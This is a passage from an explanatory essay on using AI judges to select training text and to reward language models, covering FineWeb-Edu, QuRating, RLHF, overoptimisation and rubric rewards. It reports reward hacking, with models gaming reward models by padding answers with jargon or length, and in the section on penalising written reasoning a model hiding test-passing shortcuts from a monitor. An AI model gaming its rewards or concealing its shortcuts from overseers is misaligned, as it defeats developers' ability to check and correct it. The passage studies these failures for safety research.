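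More jurors would help, but few experts volunteer. About 20 people completed the whole process in the roughly three months after Verdict's public launch in December 2025, even though Buterin had publicised it. Niemerg therefore proposes funding a project only if someone associated with it takes part. Maintainers know their own software best, but they would be comparing projects that compete with theirs for the same money.

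A committee of three, including Mehta, decides which judgements count, based on how well jurors explained them. This can remove careless answers, but it gives a few people considerable power in a scheme meant to reduce the role of committees. The organisers call the arrangement a stopgap and have asked for suggestions.

### Averaging AI and human scores

The ClimaTech Great Global Innovation Challenge, a competition for climate technology startups, combined AI and human judgement more directly. Turliuk, Sevilla and colleagues (2025) report in *Enhancing Selection of Climate Tech Startups with AI* that GPT-4o scored 57 applications and the organisers sent the top 36 to human judges. The AI's score then made up a quarter of each startup's total. In the final, an AI judge joined five human judges, and its score made up a sixth of the total.

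Across the 36 startups, the rank correlation between AI and human scores was 0.47. This is weak evidence of how well the AI judged, because the AI read the application forms while the human judges saw the slide decks. The AI ranked one startup in its top five that the human judges ranked in their bottom five, and judges had noted that its slides left out information about its team. All 36 startups had also received fairly high AI scores, which makes them harder to rank than the full set of applicants.

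The AI's scores were bunched together, as in most of the essay studies. Fifteen of the 36 startups got exactly 4 out of 5. At the cut-off, 15 startups were tied on 3.7 for the last six places, so the scores could not determine which ones the judges should see.

The AI's scores carried only a quarter of the weight, but they probably changed who reached the final. The human judges had rated startup H above startup G, but the AI gave G a perfect score, and G took one of the two places for later-stage companies. The human panel judging the finalists then ranked G second of four. The AI's score did not change the order in the final. The AI was also inconsistent, scoring startup B above startup A but choosing A when asked to compare them.

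Unlike most links in Deep Funding, every ClimaTech finalist had several human judges. But no human judge reviewed the 21 startups the AI rejected, and Turliuk and colleagues acknowledge that a strong candidate may have been among them. The organisers could have checked for this by sending the judges a few of the 21, chosen at random, without telling them which startups the AI had rejected.

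## Choosing and labelling training text by a judge's score

Companies that build language models also use AI judges to decide what text a new model learns from. In pretraining, the first and longest stage of training, a model learns to predict the next token (a word or part of a word) in trillions of tokens of text, mostly written by people and copied from the web. Much of the web is advertising, spam or lists of keywords, and there is too much text for people to pick out the good pages by hand.

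A writer seldom learns that a judge rejected their page, and loses no grade or job as a result. Developers therefore mostly test these judges by whether their choices produce a better model. Comparisons with human ratings are rare and small.

### How FineWeb-Edu chose its pages

FineWeb-Edu, a free dataset from the company Hugging Face, is the best-documented example. Penedo, Kydlíček and colleagues (2024), in *The FineWeb Datasets*, started with 15 trillion tokens of English web text, from which they had already removed adult sites, badly formatted pages and many duplicates. Having a large model read all of it would have cost too much, so they trained a small model to imitate a large one:

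1. Llama-3-70B-Instruct, a language model from Meta, scored 460,000 random pages for educational value, from 0 to 5. It awarded points criterion by criterion and added them up. The instructions told it to focus on school-level knowledge, because it might otherwise have favoured highly technical pages.
2. A small classifier learned to predict these scores from 410,000 of the pages. It turns a page into a list of numbers and combines them by linear regression, much as Page's program did with its counts of commas and prepositions.
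3. The classifier scored the whole dataset, which took 6,000 hours of processor time.
4. The researchers dropped every page with a rounded score below 3. This left 1.3 trillion tokens, about 9% of the original.

They then trained small models of the same size on 350 billion tokens from each dataset. Filtering raised the score on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of academic subjects, from 33% to 37%, where guessing would get 25%. It raised the score on ARC, a set of school science questions, from 46% to 57%. A model trained on the filtered text reached 33.6% on MMLU after 38 billion tokens, while one trained on the next best public dataset needed about 300 billion.

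These gains are real, but the tests favour the filter, because text selected for its school lessons is likely to help with school questions. Penedo and colleagues acknowledge that they tested only on academic benchmarks. They chose the threshold of 3 as a compromise between the knowledge tests and others such as HellaSwag, which tests everyday common sense. A threshold of 2 would have kept 5.4 trillion tokens, according to *GneissWeb* (2025).

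### What developers use now

Nothing has clearly replaced FineWeb-Edu. *EngGPT2* (2026) describes a model trained partly on the original dataset. *IMU-1* (2026) applies the FineWeb-Edu classifier to a different collection of web pages, with a score threshold of 2.75 early in training and 3.2 later. *TBDFiltering* (2026) uses the FineWeb-Edu instructions with a new way of choosing which pages the large model reads. It reports better data, but calls the comparison inconclusive because the two methods used different judge models.

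Much recent work extends the method to other languages. *Adapting English Quality Classifiers for Multilingual LLM Pretraining Data Selection* (2026) kept the top 10% of pages in English and 20 other languages. Even when the classifier was trained only on English scores, the text it selected produced better models than unfiltered text did. Strict filtering is harder in languages with less text. In *Toward Cross-Lingual Quality Classifiers for Multilingual Pretraining Data Selection* (2026), keeping the top 10% left so little Arabic text that the researchers had to repeat it ten times.

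The German project *Repetition over Diversity* (2026) rates coherence, information value and educational quality separately. In another German project, *From Data to Device* (2026), the developers found that a model still learned something from the text their filter had rejected, so they had a language model rewrite pages that fell just short of the threshold.

### Three ways to use the same scores

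A developer can also use scores without a strict cut-off. Suppose a judge has scored ten documents of equal length. Filtering might keep the three with the highest scores. Weighted sampling might draw three at random, with better odds for higher scores. Conditioning keeps all ten and puts a label based on the score in front of each one.

| Document | Score | Filtering | Chance of selection by weighted sampling | Label in conditioning |
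|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chapter on photosynthesis | 5 | Kept | 87% | High |
| Encyclopaedia entry on volcanoes | 4 | Kept | 67% | High |
| Algebra lesson | 3 | Kept | 42% | High |
| Election report | 2 | Dropped | 23% | Low |
| Bread recipe | 2 | Dropped | 23% | Low |
| Film review | 2 | Dropped | 23% | Low |
| Football forum | 1 | Dropped | 12% | Low |
| Poem in dialect | 1 | Dropped | 12% | Low |
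| Shop's price list | 0 | Dropped | 6% | Low |
| Spam | 0 | Dropped | 6% | Low |

In weighted sampling, a document with score s has a weight of

exp(s / τ)

and its chance of being drawn next is its share of the total weight of the documents not yet drawn. The number τ, the temperature, controls how much the scores matter. In the table it is about 1.44, so each extra point doubles the weight. Near 0, the method would pick the same three documents as the filter. At a very high temperature, every document would have a 30% chance.

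With conditioning, the model learns what kind of text follows each label. When the developer later starts a request with the "high" label, the model should write something more like the algebra lesson than the spam, even though it learned from both.

If the judge was wrong and the poem deserved a 4, filtering still removes it, and weighted sampling probably leaves it out. Conditioning lets the model learn from the poem, but also teaches it to group writing in dialect with spam.

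### Weighted sampling in QuRating

*QuRating* (Wettig, Gupta and colleagues, 2024) began with pairwise comparisons, as No More Marking does with pupils' stories. GPT-3.5 compared 250,000 pairs of texts, in both orders, on each of four qualities: writing style, facts and trivia, educational value, and the expertise a reader needs. A small model then learned to give each text a rating that fitted these choices under the Bradley-Terry model, so it could rate texts that GPT-3.5 had never seen.

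The researchers rated 260 billion tokens, selected 30 billion in several ways and trained a model on each selection:

| Selection | Average score on ten tasks | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|
| Random | 44.9 | 8.96 |
| Highest educational value | 46.7 | 10.59 |
| Weighted by educational value | 46.7 | 8.91 |
| Best writing style | 43.4 | 10.53 |
| Weighted by writing style | 45.0 | 8.90 |
| Random, with 50% more text | 46.8 | 8.46 |

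Taking only the texts with the highest educational value raised the average score but greatly increased perplexity, which measures how badly a model predicts ordinary text it has not seen. Weighted sampling gave the same average without that increase. It improved the results on all ten tasks and helped nearly as much as 50% more training.

Selecting training text for good writing style hardly helped. A judge's scores can therefore reflect a quality that people value and still be a poor guide for choosing training text. The models were small, and Wettig and colleagues are not certain the results hold for larger ones.

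### Labelling text as good or bad

*Pretraining Language Models with Human Preferences* (Korbak, Shi and colleagues, 2023) compared conditioning with filtering and three other methods. The researchers wanted models that avoided offensive language, did not reveal personal information and wrote Python code in the standard style. To apply conditioning to offensive language, they used a classifier to score every sentence in the training text and put a "good" or "bad" marker in front of each one. After training, they had the model generate text starting from the "good" marker.

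On a scale from 0 to 1, the average toxicity of the model's text fell from 0.0141 with ordinary training to 0.0011 with conditioning. Filtering also worked well but made the models less capable on two of the three tasks. Conditioning from the start worked better than ordinary training followed by a correction. For personal information, the average score was 0.0013 with labels throughout training and 0.0018 with labels only in the second half.

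The classifier that labelled the training text also scored the results, so a model that had learned to produce bad text the classifier missed would have scored better than it should have. Every model still produced bad output when given prompts designed to provoke it. The models had only 124 million parameters, far fewer than any current chatbot.

SteerLM applies conditioning to a later stage of training, in which a model learns to answer users, as a simpler alternative to reinforcement learning on scores. Dong, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *SteerLM*, used conversations from Open Assistant, a volunteer project, with human ratings for qualities such as helpfulness, humour and toxicity. The method has four steps:

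1. A model learns to predict the human ratings, on a scale from 0 to 9.
2. That model labels the answers in this and other collections.
3. A second model learns to write an answer that fits both the question and the labels.
4. The second model writes new answers with quality set to 9, the first model labels them, and the second model trains on the result.

Dong and colleagues had GPT-4 compare their model's answers with ChatGPT-3.5's on 80 prompts. Their model's total score was 79.7% of ChatGPT-3.5's without labels and 96.2% with human labels. At a later stage, replacing the human labels with predicted ones raised the score from 98.1% to 102.7%. They think the predictions smoothed out careless ratings and differences in strictness between raters. This is plausible, since a model can average out noise in its annotators' ratings, but GPT-4 tends to prefer longer answers, and the finished model's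 answers were 60% longer than ChatGPT-3.5's. In a blind test with 12 people, the model's expected win rate against ChatGPT-3.5 was 59%, with a wide margin of error.

The labels gave only partial control. Raising the toxicity setting from 0 to 9 increased measured toxicity from 0.063 to 0.104. When asked for a joke with humour set to 6 or lower, the model replied that it didn't know any. *HelpSteer2* (2024) notes that the original method doesn't force answers to match the requested labels, and describes a second version with extra training to make them match more closely.

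### How far people have checked the scores

Penedo and colleagues report that their classifier reached an F1 score of 82% at the threshold of 3. F1 combines precision, the share of the pages it kept that it should have kept, with recall, the share of the pages it should have kept that it did keep. Here, a page should be kept if Llama gave it at least 3, so F1 measures how well the small model copied the large one. It would be just as high if Llama's scores were poor.

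Klimaszewski and Andruszkiewicz (2026), in *Is a Document Educational or Just Wikipedia-Style?*, later had three master's students rate each of 100 pages using the FineWeb-Edu instructions. Their scores averaged 0.77 points lower than those of Llama 3.1 70B. The gap is probably smaller for ordinary pages, because the researchers chose pages whose classifier scores had changed most after rewriting and included an unusually large share of high scores. High scores are more often too high than too low.

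Raising the threshold can correct for a judge that scores every page too high by the same amount, but not for one that ranks pages in the wrong order. Klimaszewski and Andruszkiewicz tested for wrong ordering by having a language model rewrite 100,000 pages in the style of Wikipedia while keeping the information the same. The average FineWeb-Edu score rose from 1.19 to 1.49, and the averages for two newer Nvidia classifiers rose more, by 0.41 and 0.43 points. Depending on the classifier, about 5 to 7% of the pages scored 2 or less originally but passed the threshold of 3 after rewriting.

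As with the reworded research papers, some of the increase may have been deserved, and the automatic rewriting may have changed some content. Even so, anyone who wanted to get propaganda into training data could use the same trick, and probably nobody would read the page before a model was trained on it.

Wettig and colleagues checked GPT-3.5 only against their own judgements. On pairs of texts chosen for their clear differences, it agreed with them 92% of the time about facts and trivia and more than 97% of the time about the other three qualities. They also ranked ten texts by writing style. GPT-3.5's ranking matched theirs with a Kendall's tau of 0.79 when it compared texts in pairs and 0.61 when it marked each text separately. Ten texts are too few to support many conclusions about billions of web pages, and the researchers call for a large collection of human judgements. They also noticed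 that some texts with high educational ratings were about schools or universities and taught the reader nothing.

For *Improving Romanian LLM Pretraining Data using Diversity and Quality Filtering* (2025), researchers rated 50 Romanian texts by hand before choosing a judge. They added 50 translated pages from FineWeb-Edu but kept their existing classifier scores, so half of the reference judgements came from a machine.

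### Whose writing the filters remove

Earlier filters scored text by its resemblance to Wikipedia, books and news. *Whose Language Counts as High Quality?* (2022) tested a copy of the filter used for GPT-3 on American high school newspapers. The filter gave higher scores to articles from schools in wealthier, better educated and more urban areas, according to *A Survey on Data Selection for Language Models* (2024). *Language Models* (2023), a general guide, reports that the filters' scores also had little relation to whether a text was true or had won a Pulitzer prize.

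A judge with written criteria might be fairer than one that looks for a resemblance to Wikipedia. Wettig and colleagues tested theirs on the collection behind *AboutMe* (2024), in which website owners describe themselves. They selected 10% of the pages by weighted sampling, so a selection unrelated to a person's role would have kept about 10% of each group:

| Quality used for selection | Roles kept most often | Roles kept least often |
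|---|---|---|
| Required expertise | Postdoctoral fellow (22%), research associate (21%) | "Mommy", crafter, quilter (6% each) |
| Facts and trivia | Postdoctoral fellow, research associate (19% each) | Manicurist, "mummy" (6% each) |
| Educational value | Pathologist, speech and language pathologist (18% each) | Band, performing act (6% each) |

Some of this follows from the criteria, as a researcher's page usually does require more expertise than a manicurist's. But whatever the reason, a model is trained on less text by people in traditionally female roles. Regional differences were smaller. Selecting for writing style kept 12% of pages from Western and Southern Europe and 8% from Eastern Asia. GPT-3.5 was instructed to ignore language, but the ratings of Wikipedia articles still favoured English. The retention rates were slightly more balanced than those of earlier filters, but taking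 only the highest-rated pages made the differences much larger.

FineWeb-Edu contains a larger share of pages about education and history than the unfiltered dataset, and a smaller share about business, entertainment and travel. The model trained on it was worse at predicting tweets in African American English and posts from 4chan and Gab, two sites known for abusive content. A filter for educational value can therefore reduce a model's exposure to both a dialect and abuse. The evidence is indirect because it comes from how well the models predict such text, not from how much of it the filter removed.

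Wettig and colleagues note that researchers have documented little about how such selection affects the finished models. One possible harm is that a model will understand some users less well than others.

### Scoring text for safety

Maini, Goyal and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Pretraining*, had GPT-4o-mini score web pages for harmfulness from 0 to 5. Two cheaper models then scored the rest of the training text, and the researchers used the higher score to avoid missing harmful pages. They had a model rewrite those pages to keep much of the information in them. For example, a caption for a postcard of a lynching became a conversation in which a parent explains the history to a child. Pages with scores of 4 or 5 became dialogues in which an assistant refuses a harmful request.

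They also inserted a warning tag at random places in harmful text. This is a form of conditioning. While the finished model is writing, software can discard any continuation likely to lead to the tag. Together, the measures reduced the success rate of attempts to get harmful answers from 38.8% to 8.4%. The model did about as well as before on standard tests but refused somewhat more harmless requests. A GPT-4 model made the reference judgements for the safety scores, so it is uncertain how well they match human ratings.

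Removing harmful text without adding anything else can make a model less safe. In *When Should We Introduce Safety Interventions During Pretraining?*, Sam, Goyal and colleagues (2026) trained models on 600 billion tokens and varied when they introduced the rewritten pages and refusals. With ordinary text generation, the least safe model straight after pretraining was the one trained only on safe text, perhaps because it had never seen a harmful request and so had not learned to recognise one. The safest models were trained only on safe text for the first 20% or 60% of training, with the added material introduced after that.

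Filtering works better when the aim is to keep a model from learning particular facts. In *Deep Ignorance* (2025), removing text related to biological threats from the training data lowered a model's score on one kind of test of the subject to chance level, with little effect on its general knowledge.

Either approach needs a judge that can distinguish harmful text from text about harm, such as a history of extremism. *Towards Safer Pretraining* (2025) trained a classifier to make this distinction. For ideological harm, 64% of the text it flagged was harmful, and it missed 43% of the harmful text.

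### Choosing what a model reads about AI

Training text also includes a lot of writing about AI, including stories in which it deceives or attacks people. In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) tested whether this text affects models' behaviour. They trained 6.9-billion-parameter models on different sets of text and gave them scenarios with two options, one of them misaligned, such as deceiving the developers or avoiding shutdown.

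| Training text | Misaligned choices |
|---|---|
| Ordinary web text | 45% |
| Most text about AI removed | 31% |
| About 1% added text about AI behaving badly | 51% |
| About 1% added text about AI behaving well | 9% |

The text to remove was chosen using a list of words and phrases, which flagged 9.3% of the pretraining data. Such a list is cruder than an AI judge, which could try to separate favourable portrayals of AI from unfavourable ones. Language models wrote the added text, much of it about situations like those in the test. The benefit extended to questions from a textbook that the added text did not cover, where misaligned choices fell from 40% to 6%.

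The effect of the favourable text persisted after further training as an assistant. When the researchers instructed the models to be helpful, honest and harmless, the model trained on that text chose the misaligned option 9% of the time, compared with 34% for the ordinary model. It also scored about four points lower on average on tests of general ability.

In March 2026, OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* reported less encouraging results from a larger follow-up, which tested the same documents on a model about the size of OpenAI's reasoning model o4-mini. The documents still affected the model's answers to similar multiple-choice questions, but less strongly. In more realistic conversations, models trained on good and bad portrayals of AI behaved about equally well, and both did at least as well as a model trained on neither. The three models did not differ significantly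 when they worked as agents. OpenAI suggests that the documents may simply have made the subject of alignment more prominent. It also notes that it tried only one kind of document and may have used too few.

*Alignment Forecasting* (2026) scores text by the misalignment it is likely to cause in a model that trains on it. In one experiment, researchers mixed 100 examples of flattering business advice into 900 ordinary conversations. When they filtered the data by the forecast, training added 26% less misalignment in one model and 59% less in another, while simply halving the data did not help. In a separate test with GPT-4.1, the reduction was too small to distinguish from chance.

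## Training models to raise a judge's score

A judge that filters pretraining text scores documents that already exist. Later in training, developers have a judge score answers written by the model being trained, then adjust the model to write more answers like the high-scoring ones. The model has many more chances to exploit the judge's mistakes than a student would, because it gets millions of scored attempts and a student gets a few a year.

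### From human choices to a reward

A program can check the answer to a sum or run a piece of code, but it can't check a story in the same way. Developers need people's opinions of such work, and people can't read everything a model writes during training. The usual solution is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which *Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Regret Optimization for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) sets out in these steps:

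1. The model writes several answers to each of a large set of requests.
2. People choose the answers they prefer.
3. A second model, the reward model, learns to predict those choices by giving every answer a score.
4. The first model writes new answers, the reward model scores them, and a training algorithm makes high-scoring answers more likely.

Most reward models turn scores into predictions with the Bradley-Terry model, under which a lead of 1 point means a 73% chance that people will prefer that answer. In step 3, training reduces

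loss = −log P(the answer that people chose wins)

The loss is 0.31 if the reward model scores the chosen answer 1 point above the other, but 1.31 if it scores it 1 point below, so training corrects the reward model more strongly in the second case. In step 4, a common algorithm has the model being trained write a group of answers to the same request, then raises the probability of those that scored above the group's average.

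The method can make a large difference. The same paper cites a 2022 result in which people preferred answers from a 1.3-billion-parameter model trained this way to those from a 175-billion-parameter model without comparable training. But the reward is only an estimate of what people want, based on a limited number of comparisons, and the training algorithm maximizes it as if it were the real goal.

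### Readers' choices between stories

Creative writing is a hard test for a reward model because two good stories may have almost nothing in common. *LitBench* (Fein, Russo and colleagues, 2025) took its reference judgements from a Reddit forum where people post stories in reply to a writing prompt and readers upvote the ones they like. Of two stories that answer the same prompt, the one with more upvotes counts as the readers' choice.

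Upvotes are a rough measure, so the researchers left out many pairs. They required at least 10 upvotes for each story and a gap of at least 25% between the two. The more popular story also had to be the later one, since an older story has had longer to collect votes. In 65% of the remaining pairs, readers had chosen the longer story, so the researchers removed pairs until longer and shorter stories were chosen equally often. This left 2,480 test pairs from 2023 or later and 43,827 older pairs for training.

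| Judge | Agreement with readers |
|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, off the shelf | 58% |
| GPT-4.1, off the shelf | 70% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, off the shelf | 73% |
| Best trained judge that writes out its reasoning first | about 74% |
| Best trained judge that only names the winner | 78% |
| Best trained reward model that gives scores | 78% |

Agreement of 73% corresponds to a kappa of about 0.46, and 78% to about 0.56. Training on readers' choices improved agreement more than model size did, since small models with that training beat the strongest general-purpose judge. Filtering the pairs also mattered. A small reward model trained on far more pairs levelled off at 65% when the filtering did not account for the order of posting. When it did not account for length, the model levelled off at 70% and strongly preferred the longer story.

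LitBench has no figure for human-human agreement, so nobody can tell whether 78% is close to the best possible. Readers also upvote for reasons besides quality. Fein and colleagues read 50 pairs and found that the winners often had a twist or surprising humour. They also acknowledge that Reddit's users are disproportionately male, educated and middle-aged. A model trained to raise this score would learn to please those readers, and its writing might not suit a literary magazine.

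The researchers then tested the reward model on stories by GPT-4o and GPT-4.1. They generated 64 stories for each of 40 prompts, and 46 people compared the story the reward model scored highest with the one it scored lowest. People chose the higher-scoring story 57% of the time and the other 41% of the time, while Claude 3.7 Sonnet did no better than chance. Some of what the reward model learned evidently carried over to new writing, but people often disagreed with it even though they were comparing the two extremes of 64 stories.

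*Beyond Correctness* (2025) made the task harder by using 1,800 pairs, in English and Chinese, in which both texts were grammatical, factually accurate and similar in length. Standard reward models agreed with people 52.7% of the time and off-the-shelf judges 53.9%, barely better than guessing. Generative reward models, which write their verdicts as text, scored about 30 points higher, but results for both kinds of reward model varied widely between genres. On LitBench the two kinds had tied, perhaps because both were trained on stories from the same forum as the test stories.

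Researchers still use LitBench. *EnGRICH* (October 2026) tests reward models on it, showing them each pair of stories in both orders. *Rewarding Creativity* (2026) argues that a score or preference alone doesn't explain why one story is better, and proposes a judge that gives its reasons. Those reasons would help an editor, but on LitBench, trained judges did slightly worse when they reasoned before giving a verdict.

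### How a rising score can lower quality

Overoptimisation happens when a developer keeps raising a judge's score after the quality the score is meant to measure has stopped improving. It is easiest to see in best-of-n selection, where a model writes n answers and the judge picks the one with the highest score. This changes which answers users see without changing the model.

The usual measure of that change is the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence. For each selected answer, take the logarithm of how many times more likely selection has made it, and then average over all the selected answers. For best-of-n selection without ties,

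KL = log n − (n − 1)/n

To derive the formula, let u be the share of the model's answers that the judge scores lower than a given one. That answer is selected if the other n − 1 answers all score lower, which has probability uⁿ⁻¹. It could be any of the n, so selection makes it n × uⁿ⁻¹ times as likely as before. The logarithm of this ratio is log n + (n − 1) log u. The KL divergence is the average of that logarithm among selected answers, where log u averages −1/n, so it equals log n − (n − 1)/n. For n = 16, this is 2.773 − 0.938, or about 1.84, which means that a typical selected answer has become about six times as likely. *Theoretical guarantees on the best-of-n alignment policy* (2024) proved that the formula is in general an upper limit, because ties make the shift smaller.

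An example in *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026) shows how selection can go wrong. A model writes a good answer (quality 0.9) 49% of the time, a mediocre one (0.6) 49% of the time and a bad one (0.4) 2% of the time. The judge correctly prefers the good answer to the mediocre one, but some irrelevant feature of the bad answer earns it the highest score of all. Best-of-n selection with this judge gives:

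| Answers to choose from | KL by the formula | Judge picks the bad answer | Average quality |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 2% | 0.74 |
| 4 | 0.64 | 8% | 0.84 |
| 16 | 1.84 | 28% | 0.76 |
| 64 | 3.17 | 73% | 0.54 |
| 256 | 4.55 | 99% | 0.40 |

The judge's average score rises steadily down the table, while quality peaks early and then falls below where it started. Before any selection, this judge would look excellent, choosing the better answer in 92% of random pairs that differ in quality. A test on ordinary answers gives little warning of the decline because the ones that fool the judge are rare until answers are selected for high scores.

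Random errors alone would not cause the fall. Suppose a judge's score is the true quality plus independent noise, and both follow a normal distribution. The share of any gain in score that is real is then

Var(quality) / (Var(quality) + Var(noise))

If the two variances are equal, half of the gain in score is a real gain in quality, and choosing from more answers never lowers quality. Quality can fall only if the judge scores some kinds of answer much too high.

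### From the 2022 curves to newer results

This formula for noise comes from Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, the study that first measured the rise and fall carefully. Human labels would have cost too much, so the researchers let a large "gold" reward model stand in for people. It labelled 100,000 comparisons, smaller reward models learned from those labels, and the researchers then optimised against the small models and watched the gold score. With d as the square root of the KL divergence, the gain in gold score was

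best-of-n: d(α − βd)

reinforcement learning: d(α − β log d)

Here α describes how quickly quality rises at first, and β how quickly the judge's errors reduce that gain. If α were 1 and β were 0.25, quality under best-of-n selection would peak at a KL divergence of 4 and return to its original level at 16. The researchers fitted the best-of-n curve to results for up to 1,000 answers, and it correctly predicted results for up to 60,000. Larger reward models and more comparisons raised the peak quality, but with fewer than about 2,000 comparisons the reward models had learned almost nothing.

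Later work found the same pattern in methods that train a model directly on people's choices, with no separate reward model to exploit. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024), which used GPT-4 to judge quality, found that the curve for reinforcement learning also fitted these methods, and that correcting for length did not solve the problem. The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (April 2026) describes the pattern as consistent across training methods and model sizes.

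The 2022 study found no clean rule for how the number of human comparisons affects the curve. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, proposed one in September 2026. In a simplified model of the problem, they proved that the best achievable gain is roughly proportional to

√(min(log M, K))

where M is the number of comparisons and K is the KL divergence that the developer allows. While K is smaller than log M, more optimisation can help. Beyond that, the comparisons contain no more information to exploit, and further optimisation risks doing harm. The rule implies that human labels have steeply diminishing returns. Going from 1,000 comparisons to 1 million would raise the limit by only about 41%.

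Aouad and colleagues tested this with between 600 and 300,000 comparisons, again using a large reward model in place of people. The formula explained 97 to 99% of the variation in the best gain, and about 95 to 96% when a third of the labels differed from the noise-free ones. For the smallest reward model, log M without the square root fitted about equally well, so the slow growth is better established than its exact form. They say they have not yet tested human preferences.

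*Better Call Reward* (2026) describes a legal model whose accuracy on 84 held-out questions fell from 50% to 33% between steps 15 and 45 of a 476-step training run, while its reward rose from −0.35 to −0.09. By the end of the run, on a larger set of 320 questions, it got 141 wrong that it had previously answered correctly, and only four right that it had previously got wrong. Its answers had become 86 words longer on average, with more citations and legal jargon, so anyone who judged them by how much they sounded like a lawyer's would have thought the training had worked.

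### Rubric rewards

A single score makes it hard to tell why one answer beats another. With a rubric reward, a judge checks separate criteria, and the training software combines the results. *Rubrics as Rewards* (2025) uses criteria written for each request. In its simplest form, the reward is

r = Σ wⱼcⱼ / Σ wⱼ

where wⱼ is the weight of criterion j, and cⱼ is 1 if the answer meets it and 0 if it doesn't. Suppose someone asks a model about chest pain. The rubric might give 5 points for advising an emergency call, 3 for asking about current medicines and 2 for plain language. An answer that meets the first and last criteria gets 7 out of 10, a reward of 0.7. If the rubric has just one criterion, such as whether a sum is correct, this becomes the ordinary reward that developers use for mathematics and code.

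Rubric rewards let developers train models on medical advice or essays in much the same way as on arithmetic. They can also improve training where a program can check the answer, because a correct answer may rest on bad reasoning. *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026), a survey, reports that combining program-checked rewards for closed problems with rubrics for open-ended questions worked better than using either alone. It also describes rubrics that deduct credit for spurious steps in a mathematical solution.

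Different criteria can have different judges. *Generating Constructive Feedback on Stories via Reinforcement Learning* (2026) trained three small reward models on human ratings of feedback to writers. One scores whether the feedback addresses the most important problem, another how specific it is, and the third whether the writer can act on it. The researchers preferred these models to general language models given instructions.

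A rubric covers only what its writer thought of. An answer about chest pain could meet all three criteria, recommend a dangerous dose of aspirin, and still get full marks. Training makes such gaps more serious, because a model that happens to find an easy way to meet the criteria will get a high reward and do it more often. The judge's errors matter in the same way. If it accepts any mention of medicines as a question about them, the model can learn to mention them and stop asking.

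Developers can add criteria when they notice a fault, but new faults keep appearing. *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties* (2026) trained a model to raise a reward model's score for creative writing and added penalties as training went on. By step 10, characters were exchanging lines that sounded profound but contradicted each other. The penalty added at step 15 was for fragments of garbled text mid-sentence, and the one at step 25 was for stories of well over 2,000 words with needless extra scenes. A later penalty again dealt with length, in stories that continued past their natural end with one epilogue after another. The reward model had presumably seen few stories like these when it learned what people prefer.

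### Ratings from people who disagree

Most reward models learn from a small group of paid labellers, whose shared opinions then become the model's goal. Community Notes, a feature of the social network X, has a different kind of reference judgement. Volunteers write notes that add context to misleading posts, other volunteers rate the notes, and X shows a note widely only if people who usually disagree both find it helpful. In simplified form, the system explains each rating as

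rating = average + rater's leniency + note's helpfulness + (rater's viewpoint × note's slant)

A computer estimates all of these numbers from the pattern of ratings, so raters don't have to declare their politics. Suppose 90 raters from one side and 10 from the other rate two notes. All 90 like the first note and all 10 dislike it, so its approval is 90%. Three quarters of each side like the second note, so its approval is 75%. The formula attributes most of the first note's popularity to its slant. A rater in the middle would have about a 50% chance of liking the first note and a 75% chance of liking the second, so the second note gets the higher helpfulness score despite its lower approval.

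*Scaling Human Judgment in Community Notes with LLMs* (2025) proposes using this helpfulness score, known in statistics as the note's intercept, to train a model that writes notes. It calls this method reinforcement learning from community feedback. Since a new draft has no ratings, a reward model would have to predict its score, and as with any reward model, the model being trained could learn to exploit errors in the predictions. The paper also suggests rewarding notes that are new in style or approach, which might stop the model from settling on one formula that usually works.

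Agreement between opponents protects against one-sided notes, but both sides may share a mistake. People may also judge a note by who wrote it. *How Human Feedback Shapes AI-generated Community Notes* (2026) used GPT-5.5 to sort people's suggestions for improving AI-written notes. The categories include challenges to a claim, criticism of sources, and objections to AI writing notes at all. If such objections lower the ratings, a model could raise its reward by sounding less like an AI, without making its notes more accurate.

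Researchers have since used the method's name for a looser idea. *AI Can Learn Scientific Taste* (2026) trains a model to predict which of two papers will be better received, as measured by citations. Citations are plentiful and free to collect. But without a correction for viewpoint, they are more like Reddit upvotes than Community Notes, because a paper in a crowded field will get more of them regardless of its quality.

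### A penalty on written reasoning

Many current models write out their reasoning before they answer, and developers read it to check for shortcuts, such as making code pass its tests without solving the problem. A developer might be tempted to have a judge penalise any reasoning that mentions a shortcut. In October 2026, Google described a training run that put this kind of pressure on a model's reasoning. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) introduces the company's safety work on its new model, and the accompanying report, *Gemini 4 Argon* (Google, 2026), gives the details.

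*Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026) quotes the report's figures from a small training run that was not part of any released model. Words associated with shortcuts became 61% less frequent in the reasoning, but signs of shortcuts in the solutions became 26% more frequent. The share of shortcuts that the model did not mention rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

If the number of shortcuts rose by the same 26%, then for every 100 at the start there would have been 126 at the end, and the number unmentioned would have risen from 11 to 46. The number that the model openly discussed would have fallen only from 89 to 80. A developer counting suspicious words would have concluded that the problem had shrunk by more than half, although it had grown.

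In a comparable run where the judge could not see the reasoning, the model kept discussing shortcuts about as often as before, which suggests that the penalty caused the change. Two small runs can't show how large the effect would be in a leading model. A developer can avoid the risk by having the judge score only the final answer, then read the reasoning separately to check the judge.

### Safeguards during training

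One safeguard is to collect fresh human labels as the model changes, because a reward model is least reliable on answers unlike those it learned from. Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025) tested this over four rounds in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*. In each round, the current model answered 1,000 requests, a large reward model labelled the answers in place of people, and a new reward model learned from the labels. Overoptimisation decreased from round to round, but most of the improvement came in the first three rounds, and some overoptimisation remained after the fourth.

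Using the labels from every round worked much better than using only the latest ones. Restarting each round from the original model was also safer than continuing with the latest version, which often kept flaws it had learned early. The models were small, with at most 410 million parameters, so the direction of these results is more likely to apply to large models than the number of rounds is.

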